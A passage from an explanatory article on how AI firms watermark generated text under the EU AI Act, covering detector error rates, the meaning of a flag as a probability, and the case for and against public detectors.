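| OpenAI | textGrain | 1% target | Approved researchers and expert organisations | Whether it finds a watermark |
| Mistral | Keyrings | 0.1% target in tests | Public page and developer service announced | A conservative p-value, from TextOrca |

Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024, according to The Next Web's *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one* (2026). The threshold Google uses may differ from the 1% in the table.

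Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* offers the detector to regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups, plus some businesses that must check their own Claude output. It gives no threshold or error rate. It says a positive result is "not fully conclusive" because Claude may only have proofread or translated the text, or someone may have changed it afterwards. Neither reason covers a false positive in which unmarked text matches the key by chance. The Next Web complained in August that Anthropic had published nothing on false positives or false negatives, and the support page still had no figures in early December.

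Of the four, Mistral discloses the most about how its detector turns a score into a p-value. It gives the general form of the formula and reports detection at a stricter target than OpenAI's.

### OpenAI's figures for textGrain

OpenAI calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations". It watermarks eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex by default in the EU, and API customers anywhere can turn the watermark on. Rijo notes that OpenAI does not say which models are covered or what makes text eligible.

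In OpenAI's tests at the 1% target, the detector caught 80% of psychology passages at 200 tokens and 95% at 400. Mathematics passages were harder to detect, but OpenAI says only that the rates were "substantially lower". 樊 reports that replacing 10% of the words with synonyms cut detection of 400-token texts from 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% cut it to 17%. When each score depends on a token and the four before it, changing one token can spoil five scores. If the changes fall at random, replacing a tenth of the tokens therefore affects about 41% of the scores, and replacing a quarter affects about 76%.

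Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee offer an explanation for the weak results on predictable text. Suppose the model gives all the alternatives to its favourite token a combined probability of Δ. With Gumbel-max and the best possible detector, the length needed for detection grows roughly like 1/Δ. With the basic form of textGrain it grows like 1/Δ², whatever detector one uses. Going from 90/10 choices to 99/1 choices would then multiply the required length by about 100 instead of 10. (These are growth rates for long texts and leave out constant factors, so they don't predict OpenAI's percentages.)

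All of OpenAI's figures are detection rates, and the 1% was the company's target. They don't show how many human-written texts the detector flags with the key now in service. Outside tests of a rebuilt version of textGrain found few bad keys for ordinary prose but more for code. Those tests used keys other than the one in service.

OpenAI also lists four things that a watermark can't establish:

- how much of a text a person wrote
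- who owns the copyright or bears legal responsibility
- which account produced the text
- whether its contents are true

Li Xiang told 樊 that, for now, textGrain is mainly useful against people who copy a model's answer and pass it on unchanged.

### Article 50 and the code of practice

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires companies to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way, so that software can detect them. The duty began on 2 August 2026. According to Ball's *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (2026), an amendment gave systems on the EU market before that date until 2 December to comply. Both dates have passed. A company that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

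The article requires marking to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but sets no maximum false-positive rate. The code of practice of June 2026, which companies may sign to show how they comply, lets them choose the technique. According to Tech Policy Press' *The EU’s AI Transparency Code of Practice Explained*, this is because no single technique can yet meet all four requirements.

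The code doesn't appear to set a numerical limit either. According to the law firm PLMJ, companies must demonstrate low error rates on varied samples that include both their own and other people's content, but PLMJ gives no figure for "low". If a company runs this test with the key it has deployed, the test measures the detector's error rates, but only on writing like the samples. An average over many keys could hide a key with a high error rate.

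The code's final version allows less public access to detection than its first draft did. Creatives Unite's *The EU is drafting rules to identify AI-generated content* reports that the first draft called for companies to offer a free detection service and return confidence scores. In the final version, as PLMJ summarises it, only specialists get access to less reliable methods, such as watermark detection in free-form text. Anthropic's and OpenAI's closed detectors fit that version.

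The code also lets users export a detection result with a digital signature, a hash of the content and a timestamp. A student could use this to prove which version of an essay the university checked, but it wouldn't help them show that the result was wrong.

### From a flag to a probability

People easily read a p-value of 1% as a 1% chance that the text is human, but that probability also depends on how common marked text is among the texts being tested. If a share π of them is marked, and the detector catches a share d of the marked texts and flags a share f of the unmarked ones, then

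P(marked, given a flag) = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

The table applies this to 10,000 texts, using the 80% detection rate for 200-token psychology passages. The last row uses a bell curve to estimate how many of the same marked texts a stricter threshold would still catch.

| Marked texts in 10,000 | False-positive rate | Marked texts flagged | Unmarked texts flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
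| 1,000 | 1% | 800 | 90 | 90% |
| 100 | 1% | 80 | 99 | 45% |
| 100 | 3% | 80 | 297 | 21% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 53 | 10 | 84% |

The second and third rows differ only in the key, and the detector's output looks the same in both cases. An operator who has drawn a key with a true false-positive rate of 3% but believes the formula's 1% would think almost half the flags were correct, when only about one in five were.

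Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints* says even a 1% false-positive rate is unlikely to be good enough for education or spam filtering. That seems right for a university that screens every essay. It is less clearly right for an editor who checks one article because other evidence has made it suspect, since well over one in ten such articles may be watermarked.

For this calculation, "marked" means marked with the key being tested. OpenAI doesn't mark ChatGPT's text outside the EU by default, so hardly any essays at an American school would carry textGrain, even if half the students used ChatGPT. If one essay in 1,000 carried it, only about 7% of the flagged essays would be marked.

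Anthropic describes its watermark as "a way of determining the likelihood that Claude was involved". Calculating that likelihood requires the share of texts that are marked as well as the key. Google's Bayesian score, for example, builds in the share from its training data.

A yes-or-no answer also doesn't show how strong the evidence is. Suppose the scores of marked and unmarked 200-token passages follow two bell curves of equal width, spaced so that the detector catches 80% of marked passages at a 1% false-positive rate. If one text in a hundred is marked, a text with a p-value of exactly 1% has only about a 10% chance of being marked, while one with a p-value of one in a million has about a 99.6% chance. The 45% in the table is an average over all flagged texts. Real marked passages vary more than this model assumes, but a score that barely passes the threshold will still be much weaker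 evidence than the average flag.

A negative result can be weak evidence that a text did not come from the model. If one text in ten in a collection came from the model, and someone has since replaced a quarter of the words in each of those, then at OpenAI's 17% detection rate a negative result lowers the chance that a text is one of them from 10% to about 8.5%.

### Information needed to check a detector

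If a company discloses enough, anyone can check a p-value with a few lines of arithmetic. The textGrain score that Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee analyse is a sum of the same form as Aaronson's, so it follows the same Gamma distribution in unmarked text. For 400 distinct pairs, the 1% threshold is a total of about 448. If the reported total were 460, the p-value would be about 0.2%.

The calculation is only as good as its assumptions. To check them, an outsider would need to know:

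- how the company chose its key, and whether it tried and rejected others first
- how many tokens of context the watermark uses, and which function turns them and the key into random values
- whether the detector skips repeated pairs, and how many distinct pairs it scored in this text
- how many keys, passages and documents it tested, and how it corrected for that number
- whether the threshold comes from a formula or from sample texts, and in the second case how many there were, what kind and from which years
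- the measured false-positive rate of the key in service on several kinds of writing, and the range of rates across other random keys

None of this would reveal the key. OpenAI plans to release textGrain as open source and add details to its technical report, which should answer the questions about context and repeated pairs. Readers can't work out the last item from the code, because the rate depends on the key.

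Researchers with access to a detector could measure that rate. Text from before October 2026 shouldn't contain textGrain, so any flag on an older essay, contract or program is a false positive. As in the screening of keys, 10,000 old texts of one kind would be enough, if OpenAI allowed that many queries.

The choice of key is harder to verify. *DHMark* (2026) mentions PVMark, a system that uses zero-knowledge proofs to let the public audit a private detector. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation was done correctly without revealing its secret inputs. It could show that the company ran the stated detector with its usual key, but the proof would be equally valid if the company had picked an unsuitable key. To rule out a hand-picked key, the company could publish a hash of a secret value, wait for a public random draw such as a lottery, and derive its key from the secret value and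 the result of the draw.

### The case for and against public detectors

The Next Web reports that the investor Bill Gurley objected that a company becomes "judge, jury, and prosecutor" if only it can read its own watermark. Scott Aaronson told Byrne (2026, *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*) that he was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools. With a public detector, an accused writer could repeat the test, and outsiders could look for kinds of writing that trigger too many false positives.

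OpenAI keeps its detector off the public web because of "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives". Many people would probably treat a flag as proof, and the more texts they checked, the more false accusations there would be. Li Xiang told 樊 that people could also use a public detector to rework a marked text until it was no longer flagged. He thinks that if access is widened, there should still be limits on who may use the detector and how often.

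How much a public detector would help people remove or forge a watermark is partly an empirical question. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026) compared attackers who had no detector with attackers who had one that gave results at one of several levels of detail. Ordinary rewriting removed many watermarks without a detector, and a yes-or-no answer made removal only somewhat easier. Exact scores made forgery much easier. A p-value is nearly as risky, since an attacker can see how it changes with each edit.

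This conflicts with the needs of people who have to interpret a flag, because a p-value is much more useful to them than a "yes". Reporting only broad bands of p-values, such as below 1% or below one in a million, might be a reasonable compromise, although it would still leak some information at the edges of each band.

Milis and colleagues propose splitting the watermark between two keys and publishing one of them. Each key marks about half the tokens. Anyone can test a text with the public key, while the company tests it with both and compares the two scores. In untampered text, the scores should be similar. Someone who uses the public detector to forge or remove the mark changes only the public score, so a gap between the scores indicates tampering. In their tests, this comparison exposed most of the successful forgeries. Unmarked text can now be wrongly flagged as either watermarked or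 tampered with, so with each test at 0.1%, the company's overall false-positive rate is 0.2%.

The public detector would need about twice as much text as the company's, because half the marked tokens look random under its key. But anyone could measure the public key's false-positive rate on any writing they chose. A low rate would be little evidence about the private key's rate, because the private key is a separate random draw.
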